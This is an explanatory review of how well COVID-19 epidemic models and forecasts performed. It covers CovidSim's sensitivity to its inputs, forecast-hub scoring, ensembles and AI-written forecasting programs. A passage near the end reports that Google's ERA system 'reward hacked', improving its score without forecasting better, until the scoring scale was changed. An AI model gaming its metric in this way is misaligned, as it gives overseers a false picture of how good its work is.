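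Ferguson and colleagues warned of "very large uncertainties" about transmission, the effect of each policy and how far people would change their behaviour unprompted, but gave no ranges for the projected deaths. Their 95% interval for the IFR, 0.4 to 1.4%, would by itself turn the projection of 510,000 deaths into a range of about 230,000 to 790,000. They reported that the relative effectiveness of different policies changed little when they varied R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 or the IFR from 0.25 to 1.0%.

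### Replacing fixed inputs with ranges

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, a study requested by the Royal Society, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) measured how much CovidSim's projected deaths vary when its inputs are uncertain. CovidSim has 940 inputs, counting each entry in a list separately, but many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues varied 60 inputs in exploratory tests and kept the 19 they found to be important.

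Each of the 19 inputs varied over a range in which every value was treated as equally likely. For example, general distancing left people with 15 to 35% of their usual community contacts (originally 25%). The delay before a sick person isolated ranged from half a day to three and a half days (originally one day), and the latent period ranged from three to six days (originally 4.59).

Trying just three values of each input in every combination would take 3^19 runs, which is more than a billion. Edeling and colleagues had the computing time for 3,000 runs per scenario, so they used an adaptive method that concentrates runs on the inputs that matter. It begins with one value for every input. As runs accumulate, the computer fits a polynomial, a cheap formula that predicts deaths from the inputs. It then runs CovidSim at some new input values and calculates the error in the formula's prediction:

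$$s(\xi) = q(\xi) - \tilde q(\xi)$$

Here ξ is the set of input values, q(ξ) is CovidSim's output and q̃(ξ) is the predicted output. The method next explores the input, or combination of inputs, with the largest average error, so an input that barely affects deaths uses few runs. However, the method tries a combination only after refining each of its inputs separately, so it can miss two inputs that affect the output only in combination.

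### Sobol indices

Edeling and colleagues used the runs to calculate Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order index of input i is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[q \mid \xi_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)}$$

Each fixed value of input i gives an average output, taken over all the other inputs. The numerator is the variance of those averages across the values of input i.

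Suppose, as a made-up example, that only two inputs are uncertain and each has two equally likely values:

| Projected deaths | People isolate quickly | People isolate slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing is strong | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Distancing is weak | 20,000 | 36,000 |

The average is 20,000 deaths. In thousands, the four results differ from it by −10, −6, 0 and 16, so the variance is (100 + 36 + 0 + 256)/4, or 98. Strong distancing averages 12 and weak distancing 28, each 8 away from the overall average, which gives a variance of 64. Quick and slow isolation average 15 and 25, which gives a variance of 25. Dividing these variances by 98 gives a Sobol index of 65% for distancing and 26% for isolation. The remaining 9% comes from their interaction, because slow isolation adds more deaths when distancing is weak.

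A Sobol index depends on the ranges that researchers choose for the inputs. If the distancing input had a narrower range, its share of the output variance would fall, even though distancing would affect transmission as before.

### What the 6,000 runs showed

Edeling and colleagues examined two scenarios with all four measures. In the early-trigger scenario, R0 is 2.4, and distancing and closures start at 60 new critical care cases a week and stop at 15. In the late-trigger scenario, R0 is 2.6 and the thresholds are 400 and 300. They compared the spread of inputs and outputs using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average.

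| | Early trigger | Late trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average variation of the 19 inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average variation of projected deaths | 61.0% | 38.7% |
| Ratio of output to input variation | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| Variance due to the three most important inputs | About 50% | About 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs acting separately | Just under 80% | About 90% |

The three most important inputs were the latent period, the delay before isolation and the contacts that remained under general distancing. The latent period mattered most at the start, when it set the speed of growth. Its influence soon faded, and the inputs describing how people responded to the measures then had the most influence. Better laboratory or hospital data on the virus would therefore have removed only part of the uncertainty.

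The ratio of 3.13 compares the variation in the output with the average variation in the inputs, so it does not mean that a 10% error in one input produces a 30% error in deaths. If the output were simply the product of nine independent inputs, each with a variation of 19.5%, its variation would be about 63%, more than three times as large, but a 10% error in any one input would still change the output by only 10%. The ratio also depends on which inputs researchers include, because the average gives an unimportant input the same weight as an important one.

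For the early-trigger scenario, the report had projected 8,700 deaths, and the publicly released code gives 9,500. The average over the varied inputs was nearly twice as high, and a few combinations gave five to six times the report's figure. The report's figure was near the lower edge of the 68% interval, so about five in six of the simulated outcomes had more deaths. In the late-trigger scenario, a run with the original inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while some other plausible inputs led to that total in under 200 days.

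Part of the gap between the original result and the average arises because the input ranges were not centred on the original values. The range for the isolation delay averages two days, twice the original value, which raises predicted deaths. Household compliance with quarantine ranged from 50 to 90%, and the original value was 50%, so varying that input lowers predicted deaths. The average is therefore no more "correct" than the original run, because it depends on one group's judgement about which values were plausible.

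The spread is also incomplete. Edeling and colleagues held R0 fixed within each scenario, and the IFR was not among the 19 inputs.

Edeling and Crommelin explain why a single number can mislead when there is a hard limit, such as the supply of hospital beds. In the report, for example, with an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 400, the four measures kept peak demand at 4,900 critical care beds, just under Britain's emergency capacity of about 5,000. If that estimate were 3% too low, demand would have exceeded capacity.

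### Why the real deaths still fell outside

Neither scenario's distribution captured recorded British deaths well. Simulated deaths rose too slowly at the start in both scenarios, although the late-trigger scenario came closer. Edeling and colleagues concluded that the epidemic must have begun earlier than the report assumed. The model also did not explicitly represent spread inside hospitals and care homes, where a significant share of British infections occurred. Varying the 19 inputs could not correct either problem.

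They then tried to match the triggers to what Britain had done, but the fit hardly improved. By 25 March, with all the measures in force, the seven-day average of hospital admissions was 1,987, and about 12% of patients went on to intensive care. From this they calculated a starting trigger of 238 cases a week. That looks like a mistake, because a seven-day average is normally a number per day. If so, the weekly figure was about 1,700, more than four times the highest trigger in the report's suppression scenarios. The test therefore doesn't show how the model would have performed with Britain's real timing.

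### Chance and the size of the outbreak

In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) found that random variation between runs of CovidSim changed total deaths by around 5% and the date of the peak by about five days. Edeling and colleagues likewise found that random variation affected the output much less than the uncertain inputs did.

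*Simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic on the social network of Slovenia* (Zaplotnik, Gavrič and Medic, 2020) connected about two million simulated people to their households and to semi-random outside contacts, then ran the epidemic 1,000 times with varying inputs. When the epidemic was uncontrolled, most of the uncertainty came from R0, which ranged from about 2 to 3.9. When control measures kept infections low, the main source was the randomness of the contact network, especially in short-range forecasts.

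Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose n infected people each infect R others on average, and infectiousness varies between people according to a gamma distribution with shape k. The standard deviation of the next generation's size, as a share of its average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{R}+\frac{1}{k}\right)}$$

Ferguson and colleagues set the dispersion parameter, k, to 0.25, which means that a few people cause most of the infections. With an R of 1, the number of new infections in the next generation varies by chance by about 22% when 100 people are infected, but by only about 2% when 10,000 are. Chance therefore has little effect on projections of a national wave but can seriously affect those for a town. Rice and colleagues found that CovidSim could predict the timing of a national outbreak to within days, but that the timing in a particular town was uncertain by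 months.

### Rerunning the model with a higher R0

Rice and colleagues also tested whether CovidSim could reproduce Britain's first wave with different inputs. They started the four measures on 23 March, kept them for 91 days and set the starting conditions to give about 15,600 simulated deaths by 9 April. The simulated deaths matched the recorded ones best with an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, well above the report's highest value of 2.6. They concluded that the model would have produced a good forecast if it had been run with an R0 of about 3.5 from the start.

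That conclusion relies on hindsight, because Rice and colleagues chose R0 and the starting conditions after seeing the death figures. The match is therefore mostly calibration, and they acknowledge that changing other inputs could also have fitted the data. The model agreed less well with antibody surveys. Its best fit implied that about 10% of people had caught the virus in the first wave, whereas surveys in June 2020 suggested about 5%. Possible explanations are that the surveys missed some infections and that the virus affected older people more than the model assumed.

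Their result shows that the model's structure allowed it to produce a first wave like Britain's. A low R0 and a late start can explain much of the shortfall in simulated deaths. Both fit the earlier evidence that British modellers had assumed too long a doubling time.

Rice and colleagues also explained a counterintuitive result in the report. With an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 100, the best three-month mitigation policy cut deaths by 49%. Adding school and university closures lowered that reduction to 29%, or roughly 100,000 more deaths. In the simulation, closures protect many young people from infection during the first wave. They can still catch the virus when the measures end, and the later wave reaches people over 70 after they have stopped distancing.

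The direction of this effect depends on the scenario. In the suppression simulations, which bring the measures back whenever cases rise, closures save lives. With an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 60, adding closures to the other three measures cut deaths from 85,000 to 8,700. The harmful effect also depends on no vaccine arriving, but Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one expert worried that people would take the finding out of context and apply it to the autumn wave of 2020, when universities seemed to be hotspots.

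### What reproducing the code establishes

The Imperial team did not release the program at first, so critics asked whether anyone else could reproduce its results. The original version never became public, but the team worked with Microsoft and others to restructure it. CODECHECK (2020), an initiative that reruns the code behind scientific papers, issued a certificate for the report's results on 29 May.

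Stephen Eglen of Cambridge, who co-founded the initiative, did the check. His output files were identical to those Ferguson had generated with the new version, according to the University of Cambridge. The numbers differed from those in the published report, mostly by less than 5%. Edeling and colleagues reproduced the report exactly with the original program, but only on a particular cloud computing service. They could not get the same results on a Linux machine.

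These checks make it very unlikely that the published figures came from a copying error or from a run that nobody could repeat. Access to the code also allowed Edeling, Rice and their colleagues to test the model. But running the same program with the same inputs also reproduces any mistakes in the program. If a programming error had counted every death twice, Eglen would have obtained the same doubled total.

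Nüst and Eglen (2021), in *CODECHECK*, classify a check that code generates the stated output as verification, not validation. Verification in *VECMAtk* (Groen, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2020) also requires the program to represent the underlying mathematical model accurately. Eglen did not review the epidemiology. An R0 of 2.4 gives reproducible results whether or not it is right for Britain.

### Recht's criticism

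In the blog post *Into the Waves*, Recht (2026) calls the report "more an advocacy document than a scientific report". He argues that the modellers drew precise numbers from a model with more than 900 inputs, "almost all of which were unknown", and promised that suppression would limit deaths to 20,000, when the eventual British toll was about 230,000.

Several details in Recht's account don't match the papers. The figure of 20,000 deaths was not a headline result. The main table of suppression results gives 5,600 to 48,000 deaths with all four measures, and 20,000 appears there for a package of only three. At the lower edge of their 68% interval, Edeling and colleagues found 8,700 deaths in one scenario and a run that reached about 50,000 in the other, not the 20,000 that Recht reports. He is right about the direction, since the original result was well below the average in both scenarios.

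Many of CovidSim's inputs had no effect on the simulations, and three explained at least half of the variance that Edeling and colleagues measured, so his description of the inputs is also misleading. His criticism still partly holds, because two of those three inputs described how people would respond to measures that Britain had never tried. The model therefore depended heavily on inputs that nobody knew well.

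Only weak evidence supports Recht's comment that it is as if the team had chosen inputs to make its policy look good. The assumed one-day delay before isolation was optimistic, but the assumed 50% compliance with household quarantine was the most pessimistic value in Edeling and colleagues' range. The report's suppression scenarios also left three-quarters of workplace contacts in place, so they were milder than the lockdown that followed. Rice and colleagues point out that the team had not specifically modelled that lockdown.

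Comparing 20,000 with 230,000 deaths treats a conditional projection as a forecast. The suppression figures applied only if Britain acted at a low trigger and reimposed measures automatically for two years. If the weekly figure of about 1,700 is right, Britain acted far later than the trigger required. Recht anticipates this defence and compares it to excusing a medicine because patients would not take it. The comparison is partly fair, since a projection is little use to a government that cannot meet its conditions. Different conditions also explain only part of the gap. The modellers set R0 too low and started the simulated epidemic too late.

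His criticism of the missing ranges is more justified. Ferguson and colleagues did qualify their results in words, contrary to what he writes, but a minister could not tell from those words that 8,700 deaths might become 50,000 with the same measures and the same R0. Edeling and Crommelin make the same criticism, but they reject it as an argument against modelling and credit CovidSim with showing that Britain needed several measures at once.

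The argument against mitigation was more robust than the suppression figures, because critical care demand would still be more than double capacity even if the true figure were a third of the projection. Edeling and colleagues did not test the mitigation scenario, so their analysis neither confirms nor weakens that argument.

Ferguson and colleagues went further and called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". They said they had not considered its ethical or economic implications, although they expected the social and economic effects to be profound. Recht objects to this, with good reason. Their simulation counted infections, hospital beds and deaths. It could support the claim that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, but it lacked the evidence needed to weigh suppression against months of closed schools and lost work.

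## Comparing forecasts with what happened

Nobody can check CovidSim's suppression figures directly, because Britain never met the conditions they assumed. Forecasts of the next week's deaths are much easier to check. Dozens of teams published them every week from April 2020, and their archives show how accurate the forecasts were and how reliable their stated ranges were.

### What makes a test fair

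Forecasters should record their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. A team that tests a model on past data already knows when the waves came and may adjust the model until it reproduces them. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, which covers forecasts for the United States and Japan, calls live testing essential for judging a model's value to policymakers.

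The test should also compare the forecast with a simple baseline, usually the assumption that future counts will equal the latest count. When deaths are stable, a forecast within 5% of the truth may be no better than this baseline, but in a fast-growing wave a forecast that is off by 30% can be a large improvement on it.

Researchers who test a model on past data have to use the figures available on the day of the forecast, since later revisions contain information nobody had then. They also have to compare models on the same places and weeks, because otherwise a team could improve its average score by skipping the difficult ones.

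### Scoring the range as well as the number

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecasts' stated ranges. If a team issues 200 forecasts with 95% intervals, about 190 outcomes should fall inside them. Coverage alone is a poor measure of quality because a team can achieve high coverage by stating very wide ranges. Overall coverage can also be high even when forecasts fail in some periods. If the intervals contain 99% of outcomes in 90 quiet weeks but only 50% in 10 weeks of rapid growth, overall coverage is 94%, close to the 95% target.

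The weighted interval score (WIS) measures accuracy and uncertainty together, and lower scores are better. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. Its score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term penalises width and the other two penalise misses. The penalty is heavier for intervals that claim more certainty, so each death outside the range costs 4 points for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. The WIS combines K such intervals with the median forecast, m:

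$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose three teams all give a median forecast of 100 deaths next week but state different ranges:

| | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 98–102 | 90–110 | 60–140 |
| 95% interval | 95–105 | 70–130 | 0–200 |
| WIS if 101 people die | 0.7 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| WIS if 120 people die | 17.7 | 10.6 | 14.0 |

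For the medium forecast and 120 deaths, the median is off by 20 and contributes half of that, or 10. The 50% interval is 20 wide and misses by 10, so its score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60, which the formula multiplies by 0.25 to give 15. The 95% interval is 60 wide and contains the outcome, so it adds 60 × 0.025 = 1.5. Dividing the total of 26.5 by 2.5 gives 10.6.

The narrow forecast scores best if the outcome is close to 100 and worst if it isn't. A team gets its best expected score by stating the ranges it really believes.

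The weighted interval score is in the same units as the outcome, so large states dominate the average. A 10% miss is 100 admissions in a state with 1,000 but only one in a state with ten. Some leaderboards therefore take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, which makes equal percentage errors count about equally and can change which model ranks first.

### The American and European forecast hubs

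The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in early April 2020 as a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the hub combined the latest submissions into a single forecast, called an ensemble.

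*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) compared more than two dozen models that forecast deaths between April 2020 and autumn 2021. About two-thirds of them beat a baseline that predicted deaths would stay at their latest level, which is hard to beat when people's caution keeps deaths from growing for long. The ensemble, which combined the models' forecasts, was the most consistently accurate. Its average error was 34% below the baseline's, compared with 13% below for the median model. Forecasts 20 weeks ahead had three to five times the error of forecasts one week ahead.

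Case forecasts were less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, for one to four weeks ahead. Most models beat the baseline overall, and ensembles again did best. But during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when forecasts mattered most to hospital managers, fewer than half of the observed case counts fell within the 95% intervals.

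Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most of the infections that will lead to deaths in the next few weeks have already happened. The same is true of hospital admissions, but not of cases reported four weeks from now.

Turning points are difficult both for models that extend the trend and for the baseline, which repeats the previous week's count. Suppose weekly cases go from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 and then drop back to 2,000. For the last week, the model predicts 8,000, four times the actual number, while the baseline predicts 4,000. A model that was more accurate than the baseline throughout the rise is therefore less accurate when cases start to fall.

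The European hub, which opened in March 2021, found a similar pattern. Katharine Sherratt and colleagues evaluated its first year, during which 48 models forecast cases and deaths in up to 32 countries. The ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' case forecasts and 91% of their death forecasts. As it forecast further ahead, up to four weeks, its accuracy declined for cases but stayed stable for deaths.

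### Ranges that were too narrow

Statisticians checked one-week-ahead forecasts of cumulative deaths from 20 models that reported regularly to the American hub between June 2020 and March 2021. They divided the share of outcomes outside each interval by the share that should have fallen outside. If a 95% interval contains only 85% of outcomes, this ratio is 15%/5%, or 3.

For 95% and 98% intervals, nearly every model had a factor well above 1. Values of 3 to 10 were typical, which for a 95% interval means coverage between 85% and 50%. Models with narrower intervals were no more accurate. Each figure is based on roughly 2,000 forecasts. These are far from independent, because forecasts for neighbouring states tend to miss in the same week, but chance is unlikely to explain why nearly all the models had factors well above 1.

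The statisticians attribute the overly narrow prediction intervals to the way modellers work. Standard formulas for these intervals assume that the model is correct and was chosen before seeing the data. COVID-19 modellers changed their models repeatedly as new data arrived, and the formulas did not account for those choices. For mechanistic models, modellers typically drew input values from ranges that were also too narrow.

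They propose widening the intervals according to recent errors. Daily forecasts for 50 states give 700 outcomes to check over two weeks. If 95% of those outcomes fell between the 1st and 98th percentiles of the models' forecasts, rather than between the 2.5th and 97.5th, the team would use the 1st and 98th percentiles for its next 95% interval. The German nowcasts described earlier support this approach. However, the correction assumes that errors stay much the same from one fortnight to the next. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the latest known errors come from forecasts made 14 to 27 days earlier, so the intervals will still be too narrow when a new wave begins.

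In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) tested 22 models and three ensembles on deaths in 49 states during 2021. They used a method designed for checking expert opinion, which rewards uncertainty ranges that are both well calibrated and informative. Models with good central forecasts often had poor ranges, and most models did worse than a naive baseline. This assessment is less favourable than that of Cramer and colleagues, partly because it covers a different period and uses a different score.

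### When will the wave peak?

A hospital manager may find a WIS of 26 hard to interpret. Dautel and colleagues therefore scored models on questions that managers ask, such as when deaths will peak and how high. Only four of the 33 CDC-listed models they looked at had public archives of past forecasts detailed enough to test: IHME's, Los Alamos National Laboratory's, the University of Texas's and that of the independent data scientist Youyang Gu. They tested these four on ten state-level waves of deaths in spring and summer 2020.

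Gu's model predicted the timing of peaks best. Three to six weeks before a peak, its date was off by about 15 days or less. Across the models generally, errors in the height of the peak were around 50% that far ahead and fell to 20–25% as the peak approached. A 50% error can mean preparing for 100 deaths a day when the true figure is 200, so the forecasts of height were of limited use until the peak was close.

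| | IHME | Gu | Texas | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in total deaths over the next 28 days | 42% | 33% | 65% | 38% |
| Forecasts before the peak that correctly put it in the future | 81% | 66% | 52% | 38% |
| Forecasts just after the peak that correctly put it in the past | 79% | 90% | 91% | 100% |

A model that always indicated that the peak had passed would score 0% and 100% in the last two rows. The Los Alamos results tend toward this pattern, so the model's perfect record after the peak is weak evidence that it can recognise one.

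IHME's model sometimes gave the right date weeks ahead, but later releases often moved away from it, and users at the time could not have known which release to believe. The model's forecasts of total hospital admissions over 28 days were off by 89% on average, about twice the error of its death forecasts.

These comparisons have several weaknesses. The Texas model predicted no peak in the four summer waves, so Dautel and colleagues could not calculate a peak error for them. They left those waves out of the model's peak averages, which makes it look better than it was. They included only waves with a clear rise and fall, which favours models that predict a quick decline over those that predict a plateau. They also scored only the central forecasts and ignored the stated ranges. The four teams that kept open archives may not be typical of the 33.

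### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

In 2020 John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed, as it had in earlier epidemics. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, results that swung widely with small changes in the inputs, secrecy about methods and groupthink among modellers. Their examples included warnings that New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, when the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital peaked below 19,000. They also cited a projection of more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia lifting its restrictions, when the actual number was 896. Some politicians agreed, including New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, who said he was out of the guessing business because the early national experts had all been wrong.

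Some of this criticism confuses forecasts with projections for assumed conditions. The Georgia figure is harder to defend on those grounds because Georgia did reopen, although people there may have stayed more cautious than the model assumed.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo disputed the argument on different grounds. They replied that deaths vary so much between pandemics that one extreme event can outweigh all the others, so the accuracy of single-number forecasts is the wrong thing to judge. In their view, a government should act on the risk of a catastrophe even if the most likely outcome is mild. This is a sound argument for precaution when little is known, but it is less useful to a hospital that needs a forecast that is usually close to decide how many nurses to schedule next week.

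The hub records, most of which came later, don't justify much confidence in forecasting in general, but they do show that forecasts of deaths a few weeks ahead were useful, particularly those from ensembles. Case forecasts did badly while epidemics were growing, the stated ranges were too narrow, and long-range forecasts were poor, much as Ioannidis and his colleagues complained. They also recommended forecasting full ranges of outcomes and continually checking models against results, which the hubs were set up to do.

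### Why combining models helps

Different models make different mistakes, and some of these cancel when forecasters average them. Suppose N models have no systematic bias, each has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

The error of the average keeps shrinking as models are added if their errors are uncorrelated, but with any positive correlation ρ it cannot fall below σ√ρ, where σ is the error of one model. The table gives the error of the average as a share of σ.

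| Number of models | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 89% | 97% |
| 5 | 45% | 82% | 96% |
| 28 | 19% | 78% | 95% |

In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) measured this correlation among case forecasts in the American hub and found an average of about 0.6. When they sorted the models into four groups, the average within groups was 0.91. The hub had dozens of contributors but only a few distinct kinds of forecast, largely because most teams trained similar methods on the same counts of cases, admissions and deaths.

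If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging 28 models should cut the error by 22%. The median model's error for deaths was 87% of the baseline's, so the ensemble's should have been about 68%, close to the actual 66%. The match is partly luck, since the correlation comes from case forecasts and the models were neither equally good nor unbiased, but it suggests that shared errors are much of the reason averaging didn't reduce the error more.

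The best single model reached 67%, so the ensemble beat it by only about 1%. Dudley and Eisenberg present this as evidence that ensembles underperform. The comparison is demanding because nobody knew in 2020 which model would turn out best. An agency that had picked one at random would probably have done much worse. For influenza, the CDC's ensemble came second in the 2021–22 season and fifth out of 17 the following year. That still makes it a safe choice if the top model keeps changing.

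A less accurate model can improve an ensemble more than a better one if its errors are less correlated with those of the other models. For example, averaging two models that each have a typical error of 10 deaths gives an error of 9.9 if their errors have a correlation of 0.95. Replacing the second model with one that has a typical error of 12, but no correlation with the first, reduces the ensemble's error to 7.8. Dudley and Eisenberg therefore want hubs to reward teams for how much they improve the ensemble as well as for their own scores.

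The way forecasters combine models also affects the result. If five teams forecast 100, 110, 115, 120 and 900 cases, the mean is 269 and the median is 115. The European hub switched from means to medians in July 2021, and the median proved better. According to *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025), the American hub used an equally weighted median for cases and hospital admissions from November 2021, alongside a version that gave more weight to models with good recent scores.

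No method of averaging forecasts removes an error that all the models share. If hospitals report late and every team starts from the same undercount, the ensemble forecast will also be too low.

### Newer tests of ensembles

In England in winter 2024–25, combining models improved forecasts much more for influenza than for COVID-19. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, found that the official influenza ensembles scored 58% better on average than individual models, using a weighted interval score (WIS) adjusted for population. For COVID-19 the gain was 2%.

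They also rebuilt ensembles from subsets of the models after the season. For COVID-19, the official ensembles scored 43% worse than these smaller ones on average, and 280% worse at predicting whether admissions would rise or fall. Adding models can evidently make an ensemble less accurate. It is less clear that the forecasters could have done better at the time, because the rebuilt forecasts came from a retrospective simulation. There was also a trade-off between predicting the number of admissions and predicting their direction, so the best combination for one was not always the best for the other.

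In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Bechade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) tested 14 models and six ensembles on 324 artificial waves, with different diseases and public health responses, to avoid relying on a few real ones. Mechanistic models performed better relative to statistical ones at a 14-day horizon than at seven days. A new ensemble that adapted its weights ranked first, slightly ahead of a median ensemble. On real COVID-19 data, the individual models did worse and the median ensemble ranked first, which is a reason to be careful with methods that perform best on simulated outbreaks.

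Bechade and colleagues also found that the ensemble's error tended to be larger when its component forecasts differed more. Planners can see these differences before the outcome is known. But similar forecasts are only weak evidence of accuracy, since the models may share a mistake.

### Some epidemics are harder to forecast than others

A team's score can improve from one winter to the next just because the second was easier to forecast. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* (White and León, 2026) measures how predictable a series is by splitting it into waves of different lengths. If a few long waves account for most of the movement, the series is smooth and fairly predictable. Random noise spreads the movement evenly over all lengths.

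In California, the forecastability of influenza admissions varied widely between seasons and was higher in seasons with larger peaks. Across US states, COVID-19 and influenza admissions were more forecastable where populations were larger. This is partly because random variation matters less when counts are large. After reducing the effect of population size, White and León found that forecasts generally scored better on more forecastable series. They call the results preliminary. Raw errors from different countries or years are therefore a poor basis for comparing models, and it is fairer to compare each model with a baseline for the same place and season.

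Which method forecasts best also depends on the stage of the outbreak. In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 statistical and machine learning methods on more than 10,000 outbreaks of 13 diseases. Exponential smoothing, a simple statistical method that gives more weight to recent counts, did best before the peak, and a transformer, a type of neural network, did best afterwards. Even for forecasts one week ahead, the lowest average percentage error of any method was about 50%, though small counts inflate such percentages.

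The test probably overstates how well the neural networks forecast. Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to training and testing at random, so a network could learn from the Delta wave in one state before forecasting the same wave in a neighboring state. The simple statistical methods used only the earlier weeks of the outbreak being forecast, as a real forecaster facing a new disease would.

Prediction markets have not produced better forecasts so far. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) examines Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events. In 16 weekly influenza markets between January and May 2026, Polymarket's implied forecasts ranked in the bottom quarter of those submitted to the CDC's influenza hub. For measles, a standard statistical model that used only past counts forecast better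 than Polymarket in every month tested. In the first influenza market, traders put almost 8% of the probability on outcomes that were already impossible, such as a fall in a cumulative total.

Weekly trading was only about $15,000 to $25,000, so traders had little to gain from correcting mistakes. Dudley and Magdaleno say their method favours the markets because it includes late prices, set after new data came out. But it also includes early prices, set when traders knew less, so the advantage is doubtful. The study covers no COVID-19 markets, but it gives no reason to prefer markets to an ensemble.

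### Forecasting models written by AI

In September 2025 Google researchers reported that an AI system had written models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the CDC's ensemble. The system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), uses a large language model to rewrite a forecasting program, runs the new version and scores it on past data. It then chooses which version to rewrite next. Each COVID-19 run went through 2,000 versions. The language model writes the program but does not forecast admissions itself.

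*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports two comparisons, one of which covered the 2024–25 season. For each period, the paper's AI system, ERA, selected a program using data from the previous six weeks and forecast hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Its average weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better, was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's ensemble, an improvement of 11%.

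The other comparison produced the widely repeated claim that 14 AI-written models beat the ensemble. That comparison covered only three weekly rounds of forecasts, from 5 to 19 April 2025. ERA had built at least 34 models by copying and combining existing methods, as well as others based on new ideas. With so many models and such a short test, some could have beaten the ensemble by luck.

Both comparisons were retrospective and used the data available on 1 May 2025. The CDC's ensemble had used the figures published each week, many of which hospitals later corrected. If a state first reported 100 admissions and later revised this to 150, the ensemble would have started from 100 and Google's model from 150. Aygün and colleagues say in their methods that they ignored these differences. A forecaster who had contributed to the American hub warned in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease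 forecasting* (2025) that models that seem accurate on past data often fail in live use, partly because of such corrections.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured the effect. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed, and divided the Google model's WIS by the ensemble's:

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
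|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the figures were barely revised, the AI and the ensemble performed equally well. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the AI's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that the revised data explain virtually all of the 11% advantage. Weeks with large revisions may differ in other ways, such as falling over the Christmas holidays, but it would be a strange coincidence if the AI's advantage disappeared exactly where it had no extra information. Matching the ensemble was still impressive for an automated system.

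Google then tested its forecasts live in the 2025–26 season, submitting them weekly to the CDC's hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) before any later corrections to the data were available. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that an ensemble of AI-written models consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensembles. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that by May 2026 the ensemble had the best average score of the season for all three viruses. Bracher and Funk call the live performance convincing.

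The live results are much stronger evidence than the retrospective study. Google Research (2026) discloses that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, is a consultant on the project, but the teams submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. The live system combined many programs, whereas the earlier one selected a single program, so the live system's success does not confirm the 11% figure. Rankings also change from season to season, and one winter of results is not enough to tell how long the lead will last.

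Martinson and colleagues found that the AI system ERA stopped "reward hacking", or improving its score without forecasting better, when it optimised a score on a logarithmic scale. They also used an automated judge to check that the programs followed the epidemiological theories they were supposed to implement.

AI has a weaker record at producing forecasts directly. In a comparison on influenza data, methods based on language models did worse than models built for numerical series, and a combination of several pretrained numerical models did best.

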